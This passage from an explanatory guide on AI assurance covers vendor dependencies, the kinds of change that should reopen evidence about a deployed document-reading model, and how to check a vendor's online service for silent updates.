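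A vendor's own suppliers cause the same difficulty. The invoice reader may send images to another company's text-recognition service, which can change without the vendor's knowledge. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest asking for a bill of materials, a list of the software, models and datasets that a system depends on. Deployers should use the contract to require this list, permission to test, and notice before any part changes.

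### When to reopen the decision

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after a material change. But repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, so the deployer should record what each claim depends on.

| Change | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| New model version | Measured claims about the old version, and every proof about the old network |
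| New hardware, numerical precision or software library | Proofs that depend on the arithmetic, with a short repeat of the measurements |
| New customers, document types or proportions of them | Claims about ordinary variation |
| A newly published attack on this system or a similar one | Claims about attackers |
| A more consequential use, such as paying larger invoices automatically | The tolerated failure rate, then every claim that used it |
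| An unexpected failure, or the review date for the evidence | The claims involved |

A change in the data can push the failure rate over the company's limit even if the software stays the same. Suppose the reader fails on 0.02% of scans and 0.4% of photographs. With 15% photographs, the overall rate is 0.077%, which is within the limit. If a new phone app raises the share of photographs to 40%, the rate becomes 0.172%, or about 17 failures a day. The company should therefore track the proportion of photographs as well as the failures it finds.

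R-BED has a table of default responses to changes, based on the size of the change and how strongly the evidence depends on the changed part. If the dependence is critical, a patch triggers a review, a minor update triggers a new test, and a major update invalidates the evidence. Srivastava describes these defaults as illustrative. They are too lenient for proofs, because even a slight change to a network's internal numbers produces a different network that the old theorem doesn't cover. They also don't account for small patches that add up to a large change. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and suggests closing it with a limit on cumulative changes.

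These precautions don't help if the vendor changes an online service without telling anyone. An insurance company that uses such a service to read invoices, for example, can check for changes by submitting the same 200 old invoices every week and comparing the answers. If the service normally gives identical answers to identical files, a difference is a reason to call the vendor and start testing again. Identical answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update may affect only documents outside the 200.
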